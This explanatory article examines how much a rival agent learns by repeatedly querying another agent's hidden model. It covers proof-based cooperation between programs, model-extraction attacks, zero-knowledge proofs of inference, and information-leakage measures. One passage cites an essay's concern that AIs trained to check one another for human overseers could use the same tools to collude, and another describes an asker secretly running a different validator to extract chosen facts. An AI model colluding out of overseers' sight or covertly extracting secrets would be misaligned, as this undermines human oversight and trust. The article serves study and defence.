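# Cumulative information leakage from repeated queries about a hidden model

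## Why would an agent let a rival ask about its hidden model?

Cumulative information leakage is the total that an outsider learns about a secret by asking its keeper many questions and combining the answers. Here the secret is a model or a program, such as the weights of a neural network or the code a software agent uses to make choices. Companies that sell access to a machine-learning model already face this problem, since every query returns a little evidence about how the model works, and researchers have rebuilt models from such evidence. The problem also arises in theoretical work on how software agents with different goals could trust each other. Most of the proposed answers require each agent to let the other learn something about its internal workings.

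Two AI agents might consider a binding agreement to divide a market, or to merge by building one successor that pursues a negotiated mix of their goals. Their situation is a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a typical version, each agent gets 2 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that agent gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, so two rational agents that know nothing of each other's workings end up with 1 each. Good evidence about what the other agent will do can change that result, and the fullest evidence available is the other agent's code.

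### What open code buys

Tennenholtz gave the simplest demonstration in 2004. Each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before moving. Both players submit the same short program, which cooperates if the opponent's code matches its own and defects otherwise. Neither player gains by switching to a different program, so mutual cooperation is stable. However, one stray character in either copy would make both programs defect.

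Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, replace the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Their central agent, DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"), reads the opponent's code and checks whether any string of up to k characters is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with DUPOC. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit DUPOC, provided that its proof system proves only truths, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent will too.

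For large k, two DUPOCs cooperate with each other, even though each is waiting for a proof about an opponent that is waiting for a proof about it. When Critch and his co-authors asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would run out and the agents would defect. A resource-bounded version of Löb's theorem (a result in logic about statements that become true once someone proves them) guarantees a proof short enough to find. The argument uses a sentence that refers to its own verification, roughly "if the agents verify this sentence, they will cooperate". Verified cooperation does make a DUPOC cooperate, so the sentence is true, the agents can verify it, and they cooperate.

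That is the strongest result in favour of openness. DUPOC also cooperates with a broad class of other agents that reliably reward cooperation they can easily check. It does not cooperate with agents whose code is too tangled to analyse, which gives other agents a reason to make their code readable. Critch and colleagues also argue that the usual idea of equilibrium in game theory already assumes that players somehow understand each other's plans. Players with that much mutual understanding could use it to reveal commitments and reach a better outcome.

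Openness does not suit every agent, though. CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt, but when two CUPODs with large k read each other's code, the same theorem implies that a short proof of defection exists, and both defect. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that an institution which expects others to see its inner workings should switch from CUPOD's default to DUPOC's beforehand. These results apply to programs that are suited to formal proof. The paper lists as an open problem whether two DUPOCs could finish their search on an ordinary computer, and formal verification is far less developed for neural networks than for conventional software.

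DUPOC reads its opponent's entire code but bases its decision only on whether that opponent will cooperate in this game. A less scrupulous agent would also keep whatever else it learned from the code.

### What open code gives away

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates the damage with an example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers a split without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If it thinks weakness is likely enough, it makes an offer that a strong country 2 rejects, and they fight. Country 2 could prevent this by admitting inspectors, but they would also learn which of two sites is its weak point. As long as country 1 thinks the two sites are equally likely to be the weak point, a sneak attack isn't worth the risk, because attacking the wrong site would hurt it more than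 attacking the right one would help. After an inspection, it would know where to strike. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the countries fight even though both could have disclosed everything.

An agent's code may contain many such weak points. The capitulation threshold, the size of threat at which the agent gives in, is one that can be analyzed exactly. Never yielding to threats makes sense in the long run because, although a refusal may hurt at the time, a reputation for refusing brings fewer threats. Most agents that follow this rule would still want an exception for extreme cases. If an extortionist with a credible bomb under a city asks for a trivial sum, it is sensible to pay. Ideally, such an agent would have everyone believe that its threshold is infinite while secretly keeping a finite one. If the true threshold is a loss of 10 million, a rival that learns this can make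 the agent give in with a single threat of 11 million.

Refusing to answer only partly protects the number. Economists who study voluntary disclosure have found that, under a range of conditions, private information "unravels" because parties with good news reveal it, so others read a refusal as bad news. An agent that never gives in would be glad to prove it, so an agent that declines to discuss the matter hints that a number exists. It can refuse all such questions as a fixed policy, whatever the truth, but the policy hides much only if agents with nothing to hide follow it too. The asker also has a fair reason to ask, since anyone about to merge with an agent that third parties can blackmail is taking on that liability and would want to know its size.

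An agent that spends a fixed amount of computation on each decision would also not want a rival to know that amount, because the rival could then build a situation just complicated enough to make the agent choose badly.

States have faced a similar problem with weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control, because it must reveal enough about a state's arming to show compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. Their evidence includes Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War and the arms competition among the great powers between the world wars. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, applies this trade-off to verifying AI agreements but cautions that the comparison has limits. Some arms treaties rested partly on an acceptance of parity and mutual vulnerability,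 and a race that might give one side a lasting monopoly may offer no similar reason for restraint.

DiGiovanni and Clifton take a position between full openness and full secrecy. They give each player a device that discloses private information only to players whose own devices will disclose in return and keep to the agreed actions. The device punishes anyone else without telling them anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices the players can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that leaves each of them at least as well off as punishment would. In the war story, country 2 can then safely reveal its weak point because country 1's device commits country 1 not to attack. But country 1 will still know the weak point after this dispute, and its commitment may not cover the next one.

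The scheme also has a weakness when the device is a program that the counterpart must read, because the counterpart may extract the private information from the code before disclosing any of its own. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest separating the code for strategy from the code for private information, or putting copies of both agents in a secure box that lets them inspect each other and releases only agreed outputs. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) raises the more practical objection that requiring agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code may be unworkable and may leave them with incompatible commitments.

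The most guarded view is that an agent should reveal the one fact that matters and nothing else. *Proof of Collusion*, an online essay whose author admits that its arguments are not watertight, describes future AIs that analyse their own networks, generate proofs that they will honour a bargain, and convert those proofs into a form that hides everything beyond the proved property. According to the essay, direct access to an AI's decision processes could be "a security and bargaining risk". The essay's main concern is that AIs trained to check one another for human overseers could use the same tools to collude. It also includes an objection from a commenter, Nisan, that applies to openness and secrecy alike. An agent can write an honest program, present it as its own source code, get the other side to cooperate and then defect, because the proof doesn't show that the agent actually runs that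 program. Nisan's proposed remedy is hardware assurance, from secure enclaves (protected areas of a processor) to audits of chip factories. Everything below about leakage assumes that the agents have somehow solved this problem.

### Asking without looking

A hidden model is a model or program whose owner keeps its weights or code secret. The owner, called the holder, answers questions about it from another agent, called the asker. A property query is any question about the hidden model, from "what does it output on this input?" to "does it ever break a promise of this kind?". A verdict is a yes-or-no answer. The transcript is the asker's full record of questions and answers. Adaptive queries are queries that the asker chooses based on earlier answers. They are usually more dangerous, because each answer helps the asker target the next question.

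A holder can answer in four main ways. With direct input-output access, the asker submits inputs and sees the model's output, which may be a score for every possible answer or only the answer chosen (hard-label access). With a zero-knowledge proof, the holder convinces the asker that a statement about the model is true without revealing anything else. In a sealed check, both sides place the model in an isolated environment such as DiGiovanni and Clifton's box, where a program inspects it and releases only an agreed result. In an encrypted check, the asker runs the inspection on an encrypted copy it cannot read, and the holder decrypts only the result.

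The cryptographic versions usually begin with a commitment. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a "commit-then-prove" pattern, in which the prover commits irrevocably to a secret once and can then prove statements about it in any number of later stages. The commitment stops the prover from switching to a more favorable model between questions. It also means that every answer concerns the same model, so leaked information can accumulate across answers.

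### Five things "reconstruct the model" can mean

The number of answers an asker needs varies by many orders of magnitude depending on its goal, and one goal cannot be reached with any number of answers. Saying that some number of queries "extracts the model" means little without naming the goal, so from here on every count comes with its goal.

An asker might want the exact weights, but no number of input-output queries will reveal them for the common kind of neural network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) explain why in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Multiplying everything flowing into a unit by a positive number and dividing everything flowing out by the same number leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, as does reordering the units within a layer. Many different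 sets of weights therefore produce identical behaviour, and queries can at best narrow the search to that family.

The goal of functional equivalence is to recover any member of the family, meaning any copy that gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues built a practical attack of this kind on networks with one hidden layer, and they also proved how bad the worst case is. They constructed networks of width 3k that return a nonzero output on only about 1 in p^k of the possible inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. The asker learns almost nothing until it queries one of those inputs. With 8-bit pixels p is 256, so a contrived network 30 units wide (k = 10) can require on the order of 256^10 queries, or about 10^24.

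Many askers would settle for a copy that agrees with the original on most ordinary inputs. This agreement is called fidelity in the extraction literature. The attacker fixes a distribution of inputs and tries to maximise the share on which the copy gives the original's answer, mistakes included. Fidelity depends heavily on the distribution chosen. When Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small classifier of clothing images, changing only the random choices made in training, fidelity was 93.4% on the ordinary test images and 60.2% on uniformly random inputs.

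Equal ability at a task is a looser goal. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) defines fidelity as how well a copy matches the original's answers and task accuracy as how well it matches the true ones, so a copy that corrects the original's errors can still succeed on task accuracy. Reaching similar accuracy can take few queries. Jagielski and colleagues tested this on two standard sets of small images, one of house numbers and one of everyday objects. With 250 queries, they trained copies that were 95.8% and 88.0% accurate, where the originals scored 97.4% and 95.8%. With 4,000 queries, the copies reached 97.1% and 93.3%. The attackers had a large head start because they already held all the training images and lacked only the labels.

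The last goal is to learn one strategic quantity, such as the capitulation threshold. The extraction taxonomy doesn't include this goal. It sorts attackers into thieves, who want the model's abilities for themselves, and scouts, who want a copy on which to prepare later attacks. A negotiating rival resembles the scout but may not need a copy at all. If the holder will answer yes or no to "would you give in to a threat of this size?", the rival can close in on the threshold by halving the range with each answer, while learning almost nothing else about the model. Conversely, a copy that agrees with the original on 99% of ordinary inputs may be useless for predicting the original's response to an enormous threat, because ordinary inputs contain no enormous threats.

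## What do a zero-knowledge proof and a yes/no verdict still reveal?

A rival that halves the range with each yes-or-no answer must be able to trust the answers, and the holder could lie. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this, but its secrecy guarantee is only that the proof reveals nothing more than the statement's truth. The rival still learns that the statement is true, which is something it wanted to know if it chose the statement.

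### What the definition promises

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero knowledge in 1985, together with the interactive proof, in which a prover exchanges messages with a verifier that has no reason to trust it. To protect the verifier, an honest prover with a true statement should nearly always succeed (completeness), and a prover with a false statement should nearly always fail, however it cheats (soundness). Zero knowledge protects the prover by requiring a simulator, a program that lacks the prover's secret and has no more computing power than the verifier, yet can write conversations that look like the real ones. Because the verifier could have written such a conversation itself, knowing only the statement and that it is true, the real conversation teaches it nothing more.

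Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the condition in its statistical form. For every verifier v′ there must be a simulator z such that, for every true statement x,

½ Σₘ | P(the prover and v′ produce m on x) − P(z produces m on x) | ≤ ε

The sum runs over every possible transcript m. The left side measures how far apart the real and simulated conversations are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Many practical systems use a weaker version, in which the two may differ but no feasible program can tell them apart. The condition applies to every verifier, including one that departs from the protocol to try to learn secrets.

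A standard example uses two large networks of points and lines that are identical except for the names of their points. The holder knows the renaming that turns one into the other and wants to prove that it exists without revealing it. In each round, the holder scrambles the names again to make a third network, H, and shows it to the asker. The asker flips a coin and requests either the renaming that turns the first network into H or the one that turns the second into H. A holder that knows the original renaming can always answer. If the two networks were different, H could match at most one of them, so the holder would fail each round with a probability of at least one half. Its chance of passing forty rounds would be below one in a trillion.

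The simulator produces the same kind of record by working backwards. It guesses the coin flip first, scrambles the corresponding network, and presents the result as H. If the asker's coin comes up the other way, the simulator discards the attempt and tries again, needing two attempts on average. The record is indistinguishable from a real one, even though the simulator never had the renaming. After the proof, though, an asker that was unsure whether the two networks matched is sure that they do. The definition permits this leak because the simulator is given that fact at the start.

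Hammond and Adam-Day extend the idea to neural-network provers and verifiers that learn their protocol through training. Their simulator receives the correct answer y (true or false) and must imitate the conversation. They add a second verifier that learns to draw out conversations the simulator can't imitate, and penalise the prover whenever the imitation is poor. They prove that if a zero-knowledge protocol exists for the problem, any approximate equilibrium of the right kind in this training game is a zero-knowledge protocol.

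Their experiment on leakage was small. On 10,000 synthetic graphs of about ten points each, a heavier penalty roughly corresponded to a smaller gap between real and simulated conversations. They say these methods are weaker than cryptographic guarantees and shouldn't yet count as guaranteeing safety. They also suggest that zero knowledge could help prevent model theft, but their condition allows the asker to learn every answer y, so it doesn't hinder an asker who collects those answers as training labels for a copy.

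### Many proofs in a row

Zero-knowledge proofs stay zero-knowledge when the holder gives them one after another. The modern definition lets the asker start with any prior knowledge, so each new proof must be simulable even for an asker that has records of all the previous ones. The simulators can then run in sequence, and their errors at most add up. If each simulated proof is off by no more than one part in a trillion, a million proofs are off by no more than one part in a million. This result doesn't automatically extend to proofs that run at the same time, so designers have to establish it for those separately.

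The proven statements can still reveal a secret when combined. A simulator for a thousand proofs is given all thousand true statements, and the definition of zero knowledge does not limit what they imply together. If one proof establishes that a secret whole number is greater than 5, and another that it is less than 7, the asker knows it is 6, even if neither proof leaks anything beyond its statement.

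### Proving what a model outputs

Most work on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning is about proving only that a particular model gave a particular output. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write this statement as f(x) − y = 0, where f is the model, x the input and y the output. The model holder first publishes a commitment to its weights. The asker then sends x, and the holder returns y with a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and turn x into y. The input and output are public, but the weights are the "witness", the private data that makes the statement true.

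The simulator for this proof needs only x, y and the commitment, so the asker learns the output and nothing further about the weights, just as with an ordinary query. A thousand proven outputs therefore give the asker at least as much information as a thousand ordinary ones, and an extraction attack that works on ordinary answers also works on proven ones. The proof also helps the asker by preventing the holder from slipping in a wrong answer. If a model only multiplies its input by a secret number, one proven answer on the input 1 reveals the entire model, even if the proof is perfect.

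Cryptography can hide a computation's inputs without limiting what its output reveals. Suppose two colleagues use a perfectly secure protocol to compute the average of their salaries. Neither sees the other's figure, but each can work it out by doubling the average and subtracting their own salary. The same limit applies to more elaborate systems. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a proof system that hides the model's weights from the asker but leaves the asker's prompt visible to the provider. Wang notes that homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation can hide the prompt and that they complement the proofs. Combining them would hide both inputs, but someone would still receive the output.

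A holder can leak less by proving a broader statement, such as a score on an agreed test set, which Peng and colleagues call verifiable testing. If the proof covers only the score, a test of a thousand questions gives the asker one number instead of a thousand answers. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies this approach to language models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters. The system makes the architecture, the test text, the commitment and the score public. On a 512-token test, proving took 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, depending on model size.

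### How far proofs for large models had got by 2026

The obstacle had long been the computation needed to generate a proof. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 seconds to check the proof. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the products of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in September 2026 and found that none offered such proofs. Ansari rated the technology as "requires R&D", a label that implies roughly five to ten more years.

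Less than two months later, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that proves the output of Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one data-centre GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as serving the same model normally, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's report as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

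By those figures, proofs about very large models are feasible for anyone willing to accept the overhead, but the statements they prove are still narrow. Infobae lists three restrictions: contexts of at most 1,024 tokens, an integer-arithmetic version of the model instead of the usual floating-point one, and output without random sampling. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, adds that by default a FlashProve proof covers only one generated token, the most likely next one. Solberg is describing a competitor, but the point matters to an asker that wants assurance about a whole reply.

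Sable proves entire replies from models with around 30 billion parameters, with contexts of up to 16,384 tokens. It takes 92.5 seconds for a 4,096-token sequence. It is not zero-knowledge, so Solberg intends it for models whose weights are already public.

### What the proof systems publish besides the output

A system that hides the weights still publishes more than the input and output, and the simulator must be given each extra item from the start.

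The commitment can also reveal information about a hidden model. Sable's commitment is a plain hash of the weights, which anyone can recompute from a public copy of the model. For an open model, this lets people confirm which model they are using. If a holder committed to a hidden model in the same way, a rival who suspected it was an unchanged public model could hash that public model and compare. Mixing a secret random number into the hash prevents this test. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher proposing a successor to FlashProve, does this.

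A similar problem can affect the intermediate results. NanoZK splits a model into layers, proves each one separately, and links the proofs with hashes that commit to the values passing between layers, so an asker can count the layers. Wang argues that the hashes hide these values as long as they are hard to guess, which Wang says is true whenever the prompts are varied enough. But a rival that writes the prompts already knows them. The values are then protected only by what the rival doesn't know about the weights, and it learns more about the weights from each answer.

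Most systems don't hide the model's architecture at all. Infobae reports that FlashProve hides only the weights, and that Anthropic warns that the time taken to generate a proof could leak information about them, a risk it left outside this version. Song aims higher and lists everything the simulator may see:

- what the service already returns, including token counts
- the commitment and any updates to it
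- upper limits on the model's size
- public rules for when the service refuses requests
- a public log of outages

The design should hide a model's depth, width, number formats and hidden prompts, along with anything an asker could infer from a proof's size or arrival time. It doesn't fully do so yet. Song leaves hiding one architecture among others for later work. Song also lists the simulator as an open problem for the version that proved a 0.6-billion-parameter model in 450 seconds.

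Repeatedly checking the weights against the commitment causes a less obvious leak. Many of these systems encode each row of weights with a Reed–Solomon code. They treat the row as a polynomial and commit to its values at many more points than the row has entries. Just as two points determine a line, k points determine a polynomial with k coefficients. Each proof reveals the values at a few random points, so the asker can check that the holder is still using the committed weights. The holder can add random numbers to the row to raise the number of points needed, but Song shows that the asker can solve for the row once it has as many points as there are weights and random numbers combined. Adding fresh randomness to each proof doesn't help, because every proof reveals some of the same stored values.

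This limits how many proofs a commitment can support. Solberg estimates that a closed model would leak after about 20,000 proofs that are not zero-knowledge and keep reopening the same weights. FlashProve's commitment, which hides the weights, can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 per batch, before Anthropic must prepare a new one. Help Net Security gives a similar figure of roughly 16 million requests. Song proposes checking the values that would otherwise be revealed inside the zero-knowledge proof itself, so that the asker learns which points the proof used but not their values, which in theory removes the limit.

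Two negotiating agents are unlikely to ask each other 16 million questions. Copying a model from its outputs is a much more realistic threat, since Jagielski and colleagues copied small image classifiers with a few thousand outputs.

### An inspection on encrypted code

One proposal for an encrypted check works in four steps and uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data and obtain an encrypted result.

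1. The holder encrypts its source code with its own key and sends the encrypted copy to the asker.
2. The asker runs a program, the validator, on the encrypted copy. The validator checks whether the code is trustworthy, produces a 1 or a 0, and signs it with the asker's secret key. All this happens under encryption, so the asker can't read the result.
3. The asker sends the encrypted result to the holder. The holder decrypts it, checks that it contains only a 1 or a 0 and a signature, and sends it back.
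4. The asker checks the signature. The holder can't forge it, so the result must come from the asker's own program.

The weakness is in the third step. The holder sees a 1 or a 0 but can't tell which question produced it, and nothing forces the asker to run the agreed validator. The asker could instead run a program that checks whether the agent gives in to a threat of 11 million, and the holder would decrypt the answer and send it back. The proposal acknowledges that the asker can extract any one bit it chooses, and does not find a way for both sides to be sure which program ran.

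The protocol is not a zero-knowledge proof, though the author also suggests, with some hesitation, that it is. The definition has to hold for every verifier, including one that asks about blackmail, and a simulator given only the fact that the code is trustworthy can't reproduce the answer to that question. The protocol protects the holder only if the asker runs the program it promised to run.

A reader of the proposal worried that the asker could keep the encrypted 1 from the first round, compute the encrypted answers to thousands of blackmail questions, and see which ones matched it. Proper encryption prevents this by adding randomness, so two encryptions of the same bit look different. The asker can keep the encrypted code forever and compute as many encrypted answers as it likes, but it can't read any unless the holder decrypts them. So the holder controls the total leakage, which is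 at most one bit of the asker's choosing for each decryption.

That limit holds only if the signature carries no information beyond the result it signs. Many signature schemes include random numbers, which an asker could choose so that they leak extra pieces of the code. The holder needs a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each result, and must check each signature before sending it back.

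A zero-knowledge proof can supply the assurance the author was looking for. The holder commits to its code, runs a validator that both sides have read, and proves that the validator returned 1, so both sides know which question the answer belongs to. The asker has to reveal its test, and the holder could write its next version to pass it. The holder can't do that with the current version if it commits to the code before seeing the test.

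### A sealed room with a three-valued report

The sealed check described by DiGiovanni and Clifton closely resembles the "spur safe" in *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a future economy of emulated minds. Each agent puts a copy of itself and its source code into a sealed computing environment, where each copy spends several hours reading the other agent's code. The environment then deletes everything except one report from each copy to its original, limited to "enter into the contract", "do not enter" or "maybe".

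A copy of the agent can exercise far more judgement than a fixed validator, and both sides can be inspected at once. But both agents must trust the environment. Each original agent can believe the reports only if they are signed with its own key, so the environment has access to both keys and could sign anything. The encrypted check avoids this because the asker's key stays inside a program that the asker runs.

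The safe doesn't solve the problem of the hidden question. Before sealing the room, an agent and its copy could privately agree that "maybe" means "this one pays blackmailers". The other agent would see, at most, a harmless report. Each visit leaks little, because the report can only be one of three messages, and using it as a code makes it less useful for its original purpose. But an agent can brief its next copy on all the earlier reports, so each visit can add to what the previous ones revealed.

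### When the proof doesn't come

A holder that declines to answer a question hints at bad news even without proofs. Proofs make the hint stronger, because soundness means that the holder can prove only true statements. If the holder would prove a statement whenever it could, the absence of a proof amounts to a "no".

Suppose an agent's secret capitulation threshold is a loss of 10 million, and a rival knows only that the threshold is a whole number of millions below 1,024. The rival requests a zero-knowledge proof that the threshold is at least 512 million and receives none. It then asks about 256, 128, 64, 32 and 16 million, and again receives no proof. It receives a proof for 8 million, none for 12, one for 10 and none for 11. After these ten requests, the rival knows the threshold exactly. The two proofs leaked nothing beyond the statements they proved, and the rival inferred the rest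 from the eight missing proofs.

Without proofs, the holder could have claimed to meet every threshold, and the rival would have learned much less. Once both sides expect proofs, the holder can no longer falsely claim to meet a threshold.

A failed proof can leak information about the hidden model even when the provider is willing to prove every answer. Most proof systems work on an integer version of the model, which sometimes gives a different output from the floating-point version the provider runs. When the two disagree, an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave. Song points out that these disagreements depend on the values inside the hidden model, so each failure gives the asker a little information about them. Song argues that if an honest provider fails at any rate above zero, an asker can eventually use the failures to tell one hidden model from another. FlashProve-Next therefore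 proves statements about the floating-point computation itself and allows for rounding error. Its target is at most about one failed proof per million responses, even when the asker designs the prompts to cause failures.

If the asker can't tell why a proof is missing, its absence is weaker evidence that the model lacks the property. The proof might cost more than the deal is worth, or nobody might know how to prove the property for a network of that size.

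## How much can one answer reveal?

A holder deciding whether to answer a question needs a way to measure how much the answer would reveal. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that studies how much systems reveal about their secrets, offers several measures. In all of them, the asker begins with a list of possible secrets and a probability for each. An answer rules out some secrets or makes them less likely, and the leakage is the resulting drop in the asker's uncertainty. When all the secrets are equally likely, one bit of leakage cuts the list in half. The rival that found a capitulation threshold in ten requests began with 1,024 possibilities and ended with one, so it learned 10 bits.

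### Uncertainty before and after

Claude Shannon's entropy extends this count to secrets that are not equally likely. For a secret X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is zero when the asker is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all n possible values are equally likely. If the rival had already been 90% sure of one threshold and had spread the other 10% evenly over the remaining 1,023, the entropy would have been about 1.47 bits instead of 10, leaving much less to leak.

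The standard measure of leakage is the mutual information between the secret X and the answer Y:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains after the answer, averaged over the possible answers in proportion to their probability. Boreale and Pampaloni (2015), in *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, define leakage in this way for an asker that asks a series of questions, and prove that average leakage is never negative. A single answer can still leave the asker less certain. If the rival that was 90% sure of one threshold learns that this threshold is wrong, its entropy rises from 1.47 bits to almost 10. Losing a false belief is useful to the rival, but entropy alone would count it as a loss of information.

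Mutual information has a simple form when the holder answers honestly and the model fixes the answer. Anyone who knew the model could then predict the verdict, so the leakage equals the asker's uncertainty about the verdict just before hearing it. If the asker expects a "yes" with probability q, that uncertainty is

−q log₂ q − (1−q) log₂(1−q)

The entropy of a yes-or-no verdict is greatest, at one bit, when the probability q of a "yes" is ½. A verdict therefore reveals at most one bit on average, however the question is worded. Noise in the verdict can only lower this amount.

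### Routine passes and rare failures

Most verification questions have one answer that is much more likely than the other. Suppose a test checks for a gross defect, and the asker believes that 99% of the models the holder might plausibly have would pass. An answer with probability p reveals −log₂ p bits, so a pass reveals −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.015 bits, and a fail reveals −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits. Weighted by probability, the average is about 0.08 bits. With a million equally plausible models, a pass leaves 990,000 of them and a fail leaves 10,000.

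A routine pass reveals much less about the hidden model than a surprising result does. The amount an honest holder gives away by answering a test therefore depends heavily on whether it will pass, which the holder usually knows in advance and the asker does not. A holder that expects to fail should expect to give away more than 450 times as much as one that expects to pass.

Answers that each reveal little still add up. If each passed test rules out 1% of the remaining models, 69 passes halve the list, which is one bit, and 690 passes reveal about as much as the rival's ten threshold requests. Repeating a test reveals nothing new, and a test that resembles an earlier one reveals less than it would have alone. Lecture slides from the University of Liège show how much answers can differ, using a game in which a player hunts for a submarine on a grid of 64 squares. The first shot has a 1/64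 chance of hitting, which would reveal 6 bits, while a miss reveals about 0.02 bits. After 32 misses the player has gained exactly one bit. Whenever the hit comes, the misses and the hit together reveal 6 bits, because the player has singled out one square among 64.

The amount a question reveals also changes as the answers come in. Among the 10,000 models that fail the 99% test, a follow-up question might split the list in half and so reveal a full bit, even if it would have revealed almost nothing at the start.

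### The asker's best single guess

Mutual information describes an average over many uses, but someone protecting one secret from one rival may care more about a single serious leak. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) makes this objection. The average suits an engineer who sends many messages over the same channel, but it is a poor measure when an adversary sees only one or a few outputs.

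Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist, proposed an alternative in 2009, which researchers call min-entropy leakage. It tracks the probability that the asker would name the secret correctly if it had one guess. Before any answer, the asker guesses the most probable secret, so its chance of success, the "vulnerability" of the secret, is

V(X) = maxₓ p(x)

After an answer, the asker picks the best guess for that answer, and its average chance becomes

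V(X|Y) = Σ_y maxₓ p(x) p(y|x)

where p(y|x) is the probability of answer y if the secret is x. The leakage is log₂ of the second quantity divided by the first. *Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) sets this definition beside the one based on mutual information.

One yes-or-no verdict can at most double the asker's average chance of naming the right model. The sum in the formula then has only two terms, and neither can exceed maxₓ p(x), the chance before the verdict. An asker who starts with a one-in-a-million chance has, on average, at most a two-in-a-million chance afterward.

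Mutual information and min-entropy leakage can rank two programs in opposite order. Bultan's lecture slides *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (2021), which follow Smith's papers, compare two small programs that each hold a secret number. Suppose the secret is a 64-bit number and every value is equally likely. The first program prints the whole secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints only the last 9 bits. By mutual information, the second program leaks more, at 9 bits against about 8.2. By min-entropy leakage, the first leaks 61 bits and the second still leaks 9. After one run of the first program, an adversary can name the secret at least one time in eight, while after one run of the second it must still guess among 2⁵⁵ values.

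The 99% test usually reveals very little, but a rare fail reveals much more. If the asker starts with a million equally plausible models, their best guess succeeds with probability 1 in 990,000 after a pass and 1 in 10,000 after a fail. The average is exactly 2 in a million, double the chance before the test, so the test leaks one full bit of min-entropy but only 0.08 bits of mutual information. A holder that limits total leakage to ten bits could allow more than a hundred such tests if it counts mutual information, but only ten if it counts min-entropy leakage. The right measure depends on what the holder fears, and min-entropy leakage is the safer choice if one correct guess would ruin it.

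### Counting transcripts

Attackers seldom stop at one question. Köpf and Basin (2007), in *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks*, study attackers who recover a cryptographic key from physical traces of a device's work, such as its response time. They describe an attack as a tree in which each node is the set of keys still possible. The attacker's question divides that set into blocks, and the device's response shows which block contains the key. The attacker then chooses the next question based on that block. In the paper's small example, the attacker has three questions for four possible keys. The first separates key 1 from the rest, the second separates keys 1 and 2 from keys 3 and 4, and the third separates key 4 from the rest. An attacker who starts with the second question and then asks whichever question splits the remaining pair finds any key in two steps.

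Each verdict has two possible values, so each step at most doubles the number of branches in the tree, and k verdicts allow at most 2ᵏ distinct transcripts. Adaptive questions don't raise this number, because the asker's strategy and the earlier answers determine the next question, so two transcripts with the same answers also contain the same questions. If the asker chooses questions by flipping coins, the flips carry no information about the model. Therefore, k verdicts reveal at most k bits on average and multiply the asker's chance of a correct guess by at most 2ᵏ.

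These limits hold whatever the asker believed beforehand, which matters because the holder can't see the asker's beliefs. Researchers call a mechanism that turns secrets into answers a channel, and its capacity is the most it could leak under any starting beliefs. For min-entropy leakage, the capacity is log₂ Σ_y maxₓ p(y|x). If the model fully determines the answer, every term in the sum is 1, so the capacity is log₂ of the number of possible answers, and the capacity for mutual information is the same.

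| What the asker receives | Possible answers | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no verdict | 2 | 1 bit |
| One report from a sealed room: "enter", "do not enter" or "maybe" | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| One score on a test of 1,000 questions | 1,001 | 9.97 bits |
| A separate right-or-wrong verdict on each of those 1,000 questions | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |

A holder that proves only its score therefore reveals at most about a hundredth of what it could reveal by showing the asker each result.

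The count of possible answers has to include everything the asker can observe. A refusal is a third possible answer to a yes-or-no question. If a yes or no can arrive after any of 16 delays that the asker can tell apart, and the delay depends on the model, the reply has 32 possible forms and can reveal up to 5 bits. A holder that counts only the official answers may therefore underestimate the leakage. Köpf and Basin built their leakage model for this kind of observation.

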